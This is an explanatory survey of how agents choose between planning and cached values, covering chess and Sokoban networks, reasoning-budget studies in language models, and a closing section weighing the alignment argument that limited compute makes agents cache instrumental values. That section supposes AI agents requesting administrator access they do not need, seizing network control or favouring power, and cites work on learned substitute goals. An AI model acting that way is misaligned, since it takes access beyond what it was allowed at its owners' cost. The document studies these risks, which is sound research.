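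*CHSM8* (2026) provides a fairer comparison for a weaker program, ChessLFM. Search raised its rating from 1687 to 2001, enough to score about 86% against the version without search, but increased the time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Better training can help more than search. In the same tests, a DeepMind network with only 9 million parameters was rated 2403 without tree search and took 8 milliseconds per move. So an agent that improves with search can still be weaker than one that relies on its stored policy.

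Stored policies seem to get worse as the required plan gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested a Leela network on positions where the player can force checkmate. Without search, it solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Longer solutions give more chances for a mistake, but the first move also seems harder to find. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, and the network solved 77.2% of the mates in four it was tested on. If the mates in four reached this way are equally hard, it found the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time.

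Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, and another solved 81% of mates in four. But training a version only on puzzles made it better at puzzles and about 260 points weaker in games, so puzzle scores alone can be a misleading measure of how well an agent plays.

The comparison also depends on how an agent chooses actions from its policy prior. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) rated another Leela network at 2268 when it always played its most probable move, but at 1367 when it drew moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. Hamrick and colleagues' agents without search also drew actions at random from the policy prior, so some of the measured benefit of search may have come from less random choices rather than looking ahead.

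### Agents that plan without a separate model

Removing an agent's search doesn't test whether its network plans internally. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a network that learns Sokoban by trial and error and has no separate model or search. It processes each position several times before it moves and carries its internal activity over to the next step. It solved more levels when it had extra time before moving. This suggested that it was planning, although learned rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

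In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for direct evidence of planning. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Some probes used the activity corresponding to one square of the board to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Others predicted the agent's own movements.

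The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Each had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to work out a solution by itself. Their combined predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they ran into an obstacle. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples like these.

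Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented "never goes here" along the short route and a first step onto the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. When they did the same with routes for a box, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. So the activity that the probes read helps determine what the agent does.

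Extra time improved the plans too. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training that the probes began to work well.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six thinking steps raised the DRC's success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels that needed long solutions. The success rate declined slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking steps, it tended to push its first box about four steps too early without them, which could make the level impossible to finish.

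The agent also took extra time to plan without being prompted. It sometimes walked in circles before a push that it could not undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so it had learned to give up some reward for more computation, as a resource-rational agent should when the decision is important enough. It learned to do this without a separate arbiter to decide when to plan.

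In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared competing plans, but they had low confidence in this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analysed the network more closely and identified the parts that hold the planned routes. Some of the network's weights extend a route one square at a time, both forwards and backwards. Obstacles produce a negative signal that spreads back along a route and erases it. Where two routes conflict, the more active one suppresses the other, so the network does choose between partial plans.

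They also erased the information that some of the network's channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels that hold routes cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen route channels still cut the success rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The weights that extend a route encode where each push would take a box, so they form part of a model of the world. The agent learned this model through model-free training. An agent can therefore count as model-free in how it learned but model-based in how it now chooses.

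The network's activity along a route works somewhat like a value, but it does not reflect the 0.1 points the agent loses at each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, an AI alignment term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They note that its goal differs from its training reward, though here the difference is harmless.

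They found the same kinds of mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in Minipacman and in a different kind of network. But both teams worked mainly on one network design, whose layout matches the squares of the board. It is still unclear how often ordinary networks learn to plan in less orderly tasks.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

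Leela's policy network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, so it can't take extra time as the DRC does. But *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network looks ahead in some positions. The researchers changed a position slightly and copied the resulting activity into the network's processing of the original position, one square at a time. Copying the activity for the square where a piece would land on the third move of the winning line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

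The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move the network would have chosen after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since probes could identify the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

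The later layers tended to prefer safe moves, while the solutions often required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to reduce this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's value output had been higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose. The usual tree search also found the right moves when run for long enough.

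This is roughly the reverse of what Hardwick and colleagues found in people, who seemed to prepare a habitual response first and then replace it with one based on their goal. In the chess network, a general preference for safety replaces an answer based on look-ahead. The network may therefore have looked ahead even when it plays a wrong move.

### What it means to use a cached policy

When an agent such as MuZero acts without its search, researchers often say that it uses its cached policy, which is correct in the sense that no separate program simulates the consequences of its actions. But the network's weights may store a way of working out a plan instead of a ready answer. The DRC builds a new route for each level, including levels it has never seen, so it can't simply be looking up a route stored in training.

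The phrase also doesn't indicate how much the agent could improve with more time. A network that makes a single pass has a fixed amount of computation for each move, which limits how far it can look ahead, whereas the DRC can keep developing its plan over several steps. Anyone who removes the search from both kinds of agent should therefore also give them thinking time where their design allows it.

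An agent can also plan its route afresh while its goal stays fixed. The DRC starts its routes at boxes and targets because its weights connect targets with reward. If a target stopped giving reward but the board looked the same, the network could not detect the change and would probably keep planning routes to it. It would then fail a devaluation test even though it was planning.

To make the test fair, researchers could train an agent on Sokoban levels with targets in several colours and show it which colours earn a reward on each level. They would keep some combinations of colours only for the test. If the agent plans from the current rewards, it should push boxes only to the rewarded targets, and its internal routes should grow backwards only from those targets. If it has stored each colour's average value from training, it should keep planning routes to colours that usually earned a reward,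 even when the display shows that they no longer do.

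## Testing when language models reason and when they answer directly

A language model can also answer immediately or reason first. It makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, so it does very little computation before an immediate answer. If it writes out a chain of reasoning first, each extra token adds another pass, and later passes can use what it has already written. The answer then takes longer and uses more tokens, which users pay for.

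### What a direct answer reuses

A direct answer is a form of amortized inference because it relies on computation done during training, but it need not use a cached value. A model asked for the capital of France uses a stored fact, and a model asked to add two small numbers may use a stored procedure. A model asked whether a robot should fetch a key may say yes because keys usually helped in its training text, which would be closer to using a cached value. Or it may combine the details of the errand in a single pass, much as the chess network looks ahead.

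Written reasoning isn't always fresh planning either, since a model can write a long argument that simply assumes the key is valuable. The number of tokens shows roughly how much a model computed, but not whether it worked out the value of its options from their consequences. An observer could test this with a form of devaluation, such as telling the model that every door is unlocked and checking whether it still values the key.

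### How current systems choose

In the leading systems of late 2026, the user sets a rough level of effort and the model determines how much to reason on each request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max". Users can't turn reasoning off for Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic says the model still determines when and how much to reason. Anthropic says slightly older models may answer a simple factual question directly, and that at the "high" level they almost always reason first.

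These levels are signals, not strict token limits. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 already achieves most of its gain in capability at "high", the default, and that "max" often adds little. We would expect this if each further computation improves the answer less than the one before.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar control. Users can't set GPT-6 Astra's reasoning to "none", but they can for some smaller models. They can also change the level partway through a conversation. Google says its Gemini 3 models adjust their reasoning by default. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens. Published experiments on smaller models show in more detail how such training can work and how it can fail.

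### Charging for length

The simplest method subtracts a penalty for length from the reward for a right answer. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested it with

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − length / maximum length

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a hard problem if it uses half the maximum length, and a 10% chance if it uses a tenth. Its expected reward is −0.2 for the long attempt and 0 for the short one, so training favours the short attempt even though it is only a third as likely to succeed.

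He et al. trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics problems. Under pressure to be brief, the 4-billion-parameter model at first shortened its reasoning without losing accuracy, but its reasoning later grew longer again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. They suspect that the pressure had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. When they rewarded length instead, later training produced more repetition.

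They also found that answer length mattered mostly on problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those, accuracy was highest near the average length of a right answer. Whatever the length, the model usually got easier problems right and harder ones wrong. A rule that gives the hardest problems the most computation would therefore waste much of it.

Their alternative samples several answers to each problem and splits them into a shorter and a longer half. The reward then favours shorter or longer answers, depending on which half is more accurate. This raised the success rate by up to 4 percentage points over the same training without a length term, and the 4-billion-parameter model used up to 37% fewer tokens than it had before training.

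### Rewarding the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on the value of computation:

reward = ln(probability of the right answer after reasoning) − ln(its probability without reasoning) − γ × number of tokens

where γ is the charge per token. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39. At an illustrative charge of 0.01, a 100-token chain earns 0.39 and a 200-token chain earns −0.61. If the probability rises only from 0.9 to 0.99, the gain is about 0.10, so the reasoning is worth fewer than ten tokens. By Russell and Wefald's definition it may be worth nothing, because the model would probably have given the right answer anyway.

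In training, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept the chains with above-average reward for that question, trained the original model on them, and repeated this for five rounds. The reward can be calculated only when the right answer is known, so after training, the model must use the question alone to determine how much to reason. Because each chain is compared only with the average for its question, the better chains become training examples even when all four have a negative reward and under the theory the model should answer directly.

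The tests used two Llama models and covered school science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. STaR, an earlier method, trains a model on any chain of reasoning that leads to a right answer. The accuracies below are rescaled averages over the four subjects.

| Method | 3B model: accuracy | 3B model: tokens | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 33.5% | 0 | 45.8% | 0 |
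| Reason, from examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy between the last two methods are within the margin of error, but the new reward clearly saved tokens. The evidence that it taught the models to judge when reasoning helps is weaker. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it directly. With the new reward, the 3B model wrote 50% less on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% less under STaR. For the 8B model, both figures were 36%, so the new reward shortened its reasoning overall without making it more selective.

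### Agents that plan too often

An agent that acts many times in a row also has to decide when to replace its current plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this mainly in Crafter, a survival game where an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Each new plan used tokens, but the game paused while the agent wrote it, so planning took no game time.

| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
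|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, no extra training | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B model, no extra training | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B model, no extra training | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B model, trial and error only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B model, trial and error only | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B model, examples then trial and error | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B model, examples then trial and error | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

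Agents that planned at every step used about 70 times as many tokens as agents that never planned, and scored almost the same. In a second task, which required finding a route through a partly hidden network, agents that planned at every step retraced their steps most. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps replacing imperfect plans never follows one for long enough. An agent can therefore have a reason to plan less even when token use doesn't matter.

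Telling the 70B model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, since it tended to plan always or never. The 8B model did not learn to plan usefully through trial and error alone. It first needed examples from 1,024 games in which the 70B model had planned at varying intervals. It then learned to plan less often and more briefly. Paglieri and colleagues had removed the penalties for planning because they had often made agents stop planning altogether. The model used fewer tokens because it learned to play better.

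In a separate experiment, Paglieri and colleagues penalized agents for each token of planning. The agents planned less, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers infer that the agents had absorbed planning into their weights, which would be amortization. But perhaps the plans the agents dropped had stopped being useful. Changing the recipes for tools would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had absorbed plans for the old recipes should do badly until it planned again.

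### Whether reasoning length follows difficulty

A resource-rational agent should give up on problems where more reasoning is unlikely to help, so it should not always reason longer on harder problems.

Hu and colleagues gave models puzzles about which two variables determine an outcome, all of which could be solved with enough work. DeepSeek R1's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables and observations, and was longer for rules that made it harder to rule out pairs. R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the accuracy of direct answers from a related model, DeepSeek V3, fell quickly as variables were added. These results fit a resource-rational account, but a model that always checked everything would also write more when there was more to check. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models may instead write more because they have trouble keeping track of information.

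Wang's study of people and models is a sharper test because it compares different attempts at the same problem. The main data came from 400 visual puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people and one attempt per puzzle by each of several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. On the same puzzle, however, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures, while the models' failures were about 26% longer than their successes.

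Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. People made a median of 16 changes to the puzzle grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models tended to keep going. Their training may explain this, since a model rewarded only for right answers is not penalized for writing more, whereas a person who continues loses time.

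The pattern was similar on 144 questions that required intuitive reasoning about physical and social situations. When Wang separately analysed 86 problems about relations, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors. Because each model tried each puzzle only once, the data only allow comparisons between models on a puzzle, and can't show when any one model gives up.

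The length of a model's reasoning also depends on things unrelated to difficulty. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that reasoning on school mathematics problems was longer when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers made the model start its reasoning on every problem with each of the four words in turn.

### Counting letters

Some simple tasks seem to require reasoning every time. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested seven small and medium-sized models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The models saw sequences of 20 to 60 letters, one letter per message, and then had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. In a typical sequence, one appeared 22 times and the other 18.

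Xue and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the right answer and how much each letter affected its choice. Direct answers were close to guessing and depended far too much on the last few letters. When the models reasoned first, they did much better and gave every letter almost equal weight. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote down running counts. The reasoning grew much longer with more letters, but only a little longer when the two totals were closer.

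An agent that counts often should benefit from learning to do it directly. Xue and colleagues gave the models ten games in one conversation and told them after each game whether they had been right. The models' direct answers became more confident but less accurate. Feedback within a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, so this result doesn't rule out models learning to count directly through training. Xue and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that a deployed model keeps a running count of characters to predict line breaks. Xue and colleagues did not test the largest models.

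### Assigning reasoning budgets at random

Longer answers tend to be wrong more often, but this doesn't show that reasoning made them worse, because hard problems lead to both long answers and errors. Comparing answers to the same problem controls for difficulty, but a model may still write more because its first approach failed.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding the right answer in each 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It stops when it succeeds, and gives a wrong answer if it has found nothing after 3,000 tokens.

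| Tokens | Success among answers that stopped at this length | Success if the model may use up to this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 87.5% |

Long reasoning looks harmful in the first column of results, although every extra 1,000 tokens helps. The opposite error can occur if a model stops early when an attempt is going badly. Its short answers will then look worse, even if more reasoning would not have corrected them. The same problem affects He and colleagues' training method, which compares the shorter and longer halves of a model's own answers.

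Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem many times, with fixed sampling settings and a randomly chosen token budget for each run. When the model finished reasoning or reached its limit, the researcher would ask for a final answer in the same way every time. The researcher could then estimate the chance of success at each budget. If that chance rises with the budget, further computation helps on average, even if many long attempts fail. If it levels off while the reasoning keeps growing, the extra tokens are wasted.

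Experiments that vary how much models reason suggest that more reasoning does not always improve results. Wang cites work by Vankov and colleagues in which raising effort hardly changed accuracy in five of six tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. Limiting a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning improved its results. The best limit was 2,000 tokens on one set of questions and 1,000 on another.

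Cutting a model off mid-sentence may make small budgets look worse than they are, so researchers should also try telling the model its budget in advance. With systems such as Claude Fable 5.2, they could instead assign the effort level at random. They should then compare runs by assigned level rather than by the number of tokens used, which depends on how each attempt went.

Researchers could also test for cached values by changing which actions are worth taking. They could train an agent on tasks where administrator access usually helps, then give it tasks whose instructions make clear that access is useless. If the agent still requests access on small reasoning budgets but stops on large ones, its quick choices reuse something from training that reasoning can correct. Researchers could then vary how much the agent gained from access in training, as in the proposed test with gold coins,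 to find out whether it is reusing a value or only a habit of asking.

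## Judging the argument that limited compute forces agents to cache instrumental value

An agent that keeps requesting access after access has become useless may be acting on a cached instrumental value. According to an argument in AI alignment, limited computing power must make capable agents behave like this. The argument has five premises:

1. Working out from its ends what to do takes an agent a lot of computation.
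2. Some means, such as resources or access, help with many different goals.
3. Storing the value of such a means takes less computation than deriving it each time.
4. Training favours agents that make this saving.
5. The stored value then steers the agent's choices, and the agent does not check it against its ends.

If all five hold for the same agent and the same means, the agent will keep seeking that means even when it no longer serves any of the agent's ends.

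The theories of caching and planning support only the weaker claim that some caching is efficient. It doesn't follow that an agent will cache the value of access, because it might save as much work by storing something else. It also doesn't follow that an agent will use a cached value without checking it, since it can confirm that the value applies before acting on it.

### Instrumental value as a shortcut

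Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, describes an ideal decision-maker that stores no instrumental values. It needs only a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome and the probability of each outcome given each action. Suppose someone's sister has pneumonia, and they assign her survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. If she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3. They can therefore choose penicillin without assigning it a separate value.

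Computing expected utility afresh becomes impractical when a plan has many steps. Cached instrumental values then help if the world is regular enough. For example, if being in the car gets a person to the supermarket however they got in, they can plan the drive separately from getting into the car. But the regularity can have exceptions, such as getting in by ripping off the car door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky writes that an agent sometimes has to "toss away the cached value and compute out the actual expected utility".

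Yudkowsky accepts that planning from ends is demanding and that instrumental values save work, but thinks an agent should discard those values where they fail. A trained agent may not do so, as the overtrained rats showed. Yudkowsky also suspects that human brains don't clearly separate means from ends, although people rarely drive to a shop after hearing that it has run out of what they wanted.

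The argument works only if storing a value is better than every alternative, including other ways of saving computation, and not just better than planning from scratch. An agent could store the fact that administrator access unlocks certain files, then check whether its present task needs those files. This may take little more computation than looking up a stored value, and the agent stops valuing access when no task needs the files. Stored subgoals, routes and predictions also make planning easier.

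The means must also help with most tasks the agent actually meets, a stronger condition than helping with many possible goals. Under the break-even formula, storing a value is never worthwhile if the resulting mistakes lose as much as planning would have used.

### Why faster planning can go either way

The word "must" implies that a capable agent would need to cache however much computing power it had. This can be tested with Keramati and colleagues' rule, under which an agent plans if it expects to gain more from planning than it loses by taking the time. The table starts from the earlier example of options A and B and shows what happens when the agent can plan ten times faster.

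| Agent | Planning time | Reward per second | Reward given up by planning | Gain from planning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 s | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | cached value |
| Plans ten times faster | 0.3 s | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.45 | plan |
| Also earns ten times as many rewards per second | 0.3 s | 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | cached value |
| Plans ten times faster, and each reward is ten times larger | 0.3 s | 2 | 0.6 | 4.5 | plan |

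If only planning gets faster, the agent switches to planning. If the agent also earns rewards ten times as often, each second becomes ten times as valuable, and it goes back to using its cached value. So the rule doesn't imply that a capable agent must cache, or that it will stop caching once it has enough computing power.

The result depends on how much the reward rate rises. At 0.3 seconds per plan, the agent goes back to using its cached value only if it earns more than 1.5 per second, which is 7.5 times the original rate. Faster planning will not raise the rate that much for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for machines or people. If a task takes 3 seconds of planning and 27 seconds of acting, planning ten times faster shortens it from 30 seconds to 27.3. The reward rate rises by about 10%, so the agent gives up only about 0.07 in reward by planning, and it should plan.

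But more capable agents may take on harder problems. If a new task needs ten times as much search, planning takes three seconds again, and the saving from caching returns.

The rule favours planning for rare, high-stakes choices, so planning would probably be worthwhile when an agent is deciding whether to take control of a large computer network. An agent that follows the rule is more likely to rely on cached values in small, routine choices, such as whether to request one more permission, but the effects of these choices could still add up.

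### What training favours

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why training might favour caching to save computation. They distinguish the objective that developers train a system on from the goal that the trained system pursues, if it pursues one through its own search. They argue that penalizing computation time makes the trained system less likely to search for plans at all, because training does more of the work in advance, for instance by building in rules of thumb. But if the system does search, they argue, the penalty favours a simple substitute goal that usually goes along with the intended one, because the system then doesn't have to work out how everything around it affects a distant end.

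Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their main example. People care directly about food and pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can spend that effort on making better plans. Caring about a substitute goal helps only if its link to the real goal is fairly stable. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to save more effort in complex environments, which also offer more substitutes to choose from.

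Varied environments also push the other way, towards working things out at the moment of choice. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, in which the total optimization that goes into each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the total effort spent on training, N is the number of situations that each need a different policy, x is the amount of search the system does in each situation, and f(x) is the training effort needed to enable that search. Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of search takes 20 units of training to build. With 10 situations, a system that never searches gets 1,000/10 = 100 units per situation, while one that does 10 units of search gets 800/10 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, the first gets 10 and the second gets 18, so training favours the system that searches.

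A system that does more search can still have a stored goal, because it can search very effectively for ways to get resources. Varied training should remove substitute goals that help in only a few situations, but it may leave those that help in all of them. Removing the advantage of valuing access to resources would require some training tasks where seeking access makes the result worse. Hubinger and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing situations where a substitute goal and the intended one lead to different actions.

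Developers put some pressure on systems to save computation, as OpenAI did in training GPT-6 Astra. But a system can save computation by storing facts, procedures or a policy instead of the value of a means. Labiosa and Hanna's agent, for example, stored a policy.

An agent might also come to value useful means for reasons unrelated to computation. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers what goals a hypothetical AI system that automates AI research would have. Knowledge and resources help in so many settings that training would often reinforce pursuing them, and the system might develop something like curiosity or a drive to accumulate. Kokotajlo cites an experiment in which a small network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When the researchers moved the cheese, the network went past it towards the corner. It had learned a goal that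 coincided with the reward in training, but the experiment doesn't show that this goal took less computation to pursue.

Kokotajlo also gives reasons for doubt. Many goals would have earned high reward in training, including the ones the developers intended, so it is unclear why a system should settle on resources. Such goals are also quite specific compared with the other substitutes it could learn. Kokotajlo put the chance that substitutes or generally useful means would feature prominently in such a system's goals at 50%, and two other forecasters put it at 80% and 50%. These judgments, from April 2025, cover every kind of substitute goal, so the chance for resources or access alone should be lower.

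### Whether the agent checks the stored value

Even an efficient agent may leave some stored values unchecked. In the key-fetching robot example, an unnecessary trip wasted 9 units and a check for locked doors took 0.4. The check is worthwhile if the key is useless on more than 0.4/9, or about 4%, of errands. If the key is useless on only one errand in a hundred, the robot does better by fetching it every time without checking. So the more reliably a means helps, the less reason an agent has to check its value, which supports the caching argument in the case of means that almost always help.

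This calculation counts only what the robot loses. If an AI agent takes access it doesn't need, the agent may lose almost nothing while the people who own the system lose a lot. It will check often enough for their purposes only if its goals or training account for their losses.

Continued learning may still correct an unchecked value. Many deployed language models have fixed weights, though, so a worse-than-expected result in one task does not change the values they use in the next. In such a model, a cached value could last as long as a terminal one.

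Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, uses an analogy with genes to suggest another reason why stored values might last. A plant's genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change, because so many later genes depend on them that a replacement is hard to find. Someone could call them "terminal" and predict fairly well that the plant's other genes will evolve in ways that help pass them on, even though evolution doesn't select for chlorophyll for its own sake. Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way: people form strategies for meeting their early values, and those strategies harden and give rise to further strategies.

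If an agent's values developed like this, correcting the stored value of access could mean revising every plan that relied on it, and the agent might keep the old value to avoid doing so. The analogy shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. Many people work for money for years without coming to value the work for its own sake.

Goals that serve a further end come with limits, so it matters whether a stored value keeps its connection to an end. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, imagine a person whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but while getting cocoa powder for the cake, they must not melt the oven or smash the eggs. In a restaurant, clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every dish, so a chef who wants the restaurant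 to succeed keeps them available to the other chefs.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that an AI system whose goals were all of this kind would stay out of people's way. A commenter on their essay objects that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, and that an agent with different ends would not have that reason to leave resources for people. Caching adds another problem, because a single number for the worth of cocoa powder leaves out the eggs and the oven. An agent that acted on the number alone would lose the limits that made the goal safe.

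A stored value can keep reflecting the end it serves if the agent keeps updating it. Another comment on the essay describes an agent that manages many robots by giving everything they use an internal price. Suppose it has ten robot-hours and twenty one-hour jobs, worth 1 to 20 points. It does the ten best jobs, so one more hour would be worth 10 points. After it gains ten more hours, it can do every job, and a further hour is worth nothing. An agent that updates the price will then stop acquiring hours, while one that still uses the cached price of 10 will continue.

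### A reward that mixes means with ends

Treating a means as rewarding in itself can do far more damage than acting on an outdated estimate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an agent that moves between three states. The common state gives no reward, and each attempt to leave it has only a small chance of success, say 0.01. Success takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward, say 20, and returns it to the common state. With these values, the best policy is always to try to move on, which earns about 0.19 per step on average.

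Now suppose the agent receives a reward that mixes in some of each state's value:

mixed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. The values in the table are for the best policy with β = 0.1, measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
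| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

Always moving on now earns about 0.21 per step in mixed reward, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.96, so the agent stays there permanently. It then loses 1 point of true reward per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to cause this failure. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a tiny β causes it if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

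Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* helps explain why. An event's instrumental value depends on what comes later, so adding up the instrumental values of many events can count the same benefit more than once. Here the instrumental goal has a high value because a reward of 20 should follow it. The agent collects a share of that 20 at every step, even though it never receives the reward itself.

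An agent that caches the same values but keeps them separate from its reward doesn't make this mistake. At the instrumental goal, it loses 1 point at that step whatever it does. Staying leads to a state worth 18.6 and moving to one worth 19.8, so it moves. Caching therefore produces the failure only if something also turns the cached value into a reward.

Marklund and colleagues describe how a system that learns a reward function from people's choices can mistake what people value as a means for what they value in itself. For example, if someone eats vegetables for their health, the system may conclude that they like the taste. In their model, people compare single steps partly by what they expect to follow, but the learning method assumes that people care only about immediate reward. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function, apart from a constant.

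Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in 2018 when they trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The theorem about small degrees of conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for most real systems. They suggest that the danger is greatest when an agent can't often reach high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. In their examples, the fault comes from a reward function that people supplied or that a system learned from people. The result is good evidence that treating means as ends can be disastrous, but it does not show that limited computation leads an agent to do so.

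### Means and ends in language models' preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models value some situations for what they lead to. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the better ending and the other a 20% chance. The researchers asked the models to choose between many pairs of situations and used the answers to work out a utility for each situation.

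If a model values the starting situations only as means, their utilities should follow from the utilities of the endings and the probability of reaching each one. For example, if the two endings have utilities of 1 and 0, and two starting situations lead to the first ending with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, those situations should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. So the pattern depends on how events usually lead to one another.

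This is evidence that the models' preferences distinguish means from ends, but it doesn't show whether a model stored the value of hard work or derived it when asked. An accurate cached value and a fresh calculation would both give 0.7. The models could answer only "A" or "B", so they couldn't write out reasoning first, but a network can combine several facts in a single pass.

Mazeika and colleagues also scored a wider set of outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference did not change with capability. More capable models tended to oppose coercive power more strongly, with some exceptions. If greater capability made models store a higher value for power, the preference for non-coercive power should have grown.

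The evidence is weak in either direction. The models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they stated preferences without having to act on them. Many outcomes that give an AI power, such as receiving a large sum of money, are also attractive for other reasons, so a model could favour them without valuing power itself.
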